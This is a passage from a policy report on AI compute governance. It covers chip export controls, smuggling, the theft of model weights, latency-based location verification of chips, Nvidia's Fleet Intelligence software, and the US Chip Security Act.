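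Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI found and measured them partly from satellite images and building permits, and estimated their power from the cooling equipment. In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs in 2025, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images showed that at least 33 were hot.

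Outsiders can see the building and its power supply, but not which model the chips are training or who is renting them. Smaller clusters are also much harder to notice. The 757 H100s that could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in five months would need about a megawatt, no more than many ordinary factories use. Power demand is therefore good evidence of frontier training, but not of someone repeating work from two years earlier.

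Chips become outdated quickly, which helps the regulator. Between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, total processing performance (TPP) rose about sevenfold, so 100,000 stockpiled A100s can do only as much arithmetic as about 14,000 B200s. A pistol from 1920 is about as dangerous as a new one, so a gun control has to hold for decades to keep its effect. A chip control that fails after three years can still leave a rival well behind, though the old chips remain useful for smaller models.

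### The case for controlling computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names the four grounds given earlier for controlling AI through its hardware: computing is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in supply, a combination that data and algorithms lack. These properties could let a government find out who is training large models, direct chips towards or away from particular users, and enforce rules by withholding chips or limiting what they do.

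The properties also depend on one another. Seeing a data centre is more useful if an official can estimate from its size how large a model it could train. Refusing a buyer works only if there are few other sellers. Gun receivers are excludable in the narrow sense that a dealer can refuse a customer, but the customer can make one at home.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues accepted that small models can be dangerous, that better algorithms reduce the computing needed, and that governments could misuse their new powers. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

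Their claim about excludability was weaker in practice than in principle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described high-end chips as easy to smuggle and noted that nobody could determine a chip's location or owner after export. Nvidia can refuse its own customers, but not those a distributor later sells to. As for quantifiability, BIS correctly measured the H20's arithmetic performance but left out the memory bandwidth that made the chip valuable.

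Better algorithms create a further difficulty for chip controls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these improvements: more developers can afford a given ability (the access effect), and developers with the most computing power can reach new abilities first (the performance effect). If they are right, chip controls cannot keep an ability scarce permanently, but they can give governments some time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the many cheaper ones that follow.

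### A buyer with a government behind it

Most people who buy gun kits have a few hundred dollars to spend and may go to prison if they break the law. By contrast, China's government started the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), enough to build two factories at TSMC's Arizona prices. The fund can't buy an EUV machine, so its money is most useful for parts that another supplier sells or that Chinese engineers can replace with a substitute.

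The expected penalty, *P*, hardly applies to such a buyer and falls mainly on distributors and cloud companies. One of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling. The company says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in sworn testimony on 1 December 2026 that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Earlier that autumn, Nvidia had called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has.

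A wealthy buyer can also stockpile. Samsung reportedly sent 7 million memory stacks to China in the month before the HBM rule took effect. Gun owners stockpile too when they expect a ban, but on a smaller scale. Stockpiled chips lose value faster than guns, but lithography machines stay useful longer than chips, so a delay in controlling the machines does more lasting harm.

Unlike guns, AI chips can be used remotely from another country. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which leaves customs officers with no shipment to stop. In one respect, this is better for the regulator than smuggling, because the data centre can cut the customer off the same day.

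The November 2026 rule responded partly by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements. He worried that the rules were "vilifying an entire region".

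Finally, chip controls can help the buyer's domestic industry. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Precursor controls also pushed producers towards substitute chemicals, but those did not lead to a rival industry that could export worldwide.

Huang's argument is stronger for chip design than for manufacturing. Huawei can already design competitive systems such as the CloudMatrix, and it learns from its customers. But SMIC lacks EUV machines, and receiving more orders does not change that.

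### Why weights resemble neither

A one-terabyte file of model weights fits on a drive that costs about $100, and a connection of 10 billion bits a second can send it in 13 minutes. A thief gets a finished model, and the original owner still has it too. Seizing one copy doesn't remove any others.

Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks came from people with permitted access, so a border control would not have stopped them. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws.

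The file for a 3D-printed gun is more like model weights than a receiver is, because both the file and the weights are easy to copy. But someone who downloads a gun file still has to print the parts, assemble them and find ammunition, whereas copied weights are a complete model that needs only hardware to run on.

Once someone has a model's weights, the remaining physical limit is the hardware needed to run them. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers. A criminal group could afford that, but could not serve millions of users or run hundreds of thousands of AI agents with it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that stolen or published weights become less useful on their own if models need more computing to answer each question. On this view, chip controls limit how much someone can do with stolen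 weights, but can't prevent the theft.

The sensible place to control unpublished weights is the developer's own computer system, through restrictions on staff access and outgoing data. A government can use export licensing rules to punish a company that deliberately sends its weights abroad, but those rules do little to stop theft.

### Checking where a chip is

Regulators can require a chip to report on itself after the sale, which they can't do with a receiver. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts chips, which engineers can design to include checks, with the raw substances that governments control in chemistry and biology. Like a catch-all control, such a check concerns how an item is used, but it can produce new evidence for years, while a catch-all control relies on what the exporter knew beforehand.

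The best-developed method measures delay. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuitry and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

*d* ≤ *s* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server, *s* is the signal speed, *t* is the total time and *p* is the least time the chip needs to compute its answer. Dividing by two accounts for the return journey. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds and needs at least 1 millisecond to compute its answer, it is at most 700 kilometres away. China's nearest province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal would need almost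 20 milliseconds to go there and back by fibre.

A chip's owner can delay its reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean diversion or a congested network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges this method harder to fool than inferring location from internet addresses, and harder than satellite positioning or radio tags, which require the regulator to trust what the device reports.

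With several landmarks, the server can narrow the location to the area within the maximum distance from each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding data about the network where accuracy matters most, such as near a border with a restricted country. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a check there would need a response within about 2 milliseconds.

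The method works only if the key stays secret. If someone extracted it, a device in a permitted country could respond in place of a chip in a forbidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the basic software that runs a chip) is probably not secure enough for some verification purposes, so those might need new chips.

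### What companies have tested

That paper estimated that ping-based tracking, its name for the timing method, was two to four years away and described it as relatively imprecise. A rudimentary prototype worked on H100s sooner than that, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which also reports that manufacturers could automate the check through a firmware update. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

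Nvidia's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers to install that it announced in December 2025. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, it estimates which country a chip is in from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The service also checks cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, while BIS had approved 879,000 for China alone in about six months.

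These trials show that the timing works when the customer cooperates. Smugglers have a strong incentive to disconnect the chip or tamper with the software, and no public test has measured how well the system works against a well-funded owner who does either. If reporting is compulsory, inspectors can still use a missing report to identify which data centre to visit.

### Security and privacy objections

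In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and has not confirmed it. Still, its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible.

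The security objection is more serious for functions that can disable a chip. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. An attacker who gained control of such a switch could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. A timing check carries less risk because it only responds to a query, but any new firmware can contain flaws.

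The check reveals which chip responded and roughly where it is, and does not require information about what the chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including Nvidia's measurements of usage, configuration and errors. Many customers want this data for maintenance but might not want an American company to hold it. Foreign governments have a similar worry. China alleged that the H20 had security risks, including tracking and shutdown functions, and a compulsory American check would give Chinese officials another reason to favour Huawei.

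Some proposals go well beyond checking a chip's location. Chips could require a fresh cryptographic licence at regular intervals, refuse certain kinds of work, or connect to only a limited number of other chips. Suppose a diverted chip is worth $30,000 over four years of use, and its licence expires after three months. If the lock works, the smuggler gets a sixteenth of that value, or about $1,900. The limit on connections would prevent a buyer from joining many weak chips into a large cluster. But these functions make the chip less trustworthy to lawful buyers, and nobody has shown publicly that they can withstand years of tampering by a hostile owner.

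### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. Changes marked in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) show that by July 2025 the bill's drafters had extended the deadline to a year and allowed inspections or company certifications instead. They had also dropped plans to study ways to check what chips compute and to alter illegally acquired chips.

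The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, its main sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a product. Companies could meet this requirement with on-site audits, attestations from an American or otherwise trusted operator, timing checks, or another method the Commerce Department accepts.

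The bill is therefore weaker than press descriptions of compulsory location tracking suggest. Audits can still work well. If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 50 chosen at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But someone has to travel to each site, and chips can disappear the day after a visit. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that timing checks are the hardest option to evade and that CSET found them the cheapest in September 2026.

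Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any physical change to the hardware. It excludes gaming chips and chips inside the United States, and it puts the duty on chip designers, not foundries. The department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and its other powers had not dealt with foreign rivals. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

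The final rule would be due a year after enactment. The department would have another year to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the act becomes law at the end of 2026, those mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, when most of the chips now on sale would be old.

Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the bill and the MATCH Act the last approval they needed to join the final defence package. Both still awaited a vote. Eastland describes the negotiated version of the bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it appears to keep the choice of methods.

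Even with perfect enforcement, the act would do nothing about a chip that falls below the control list's threshold, a die that Huawei orders through a front company, or memory detached from a cheap processor. It would make it possible to detect that a controlled chip had moved, but not to switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.
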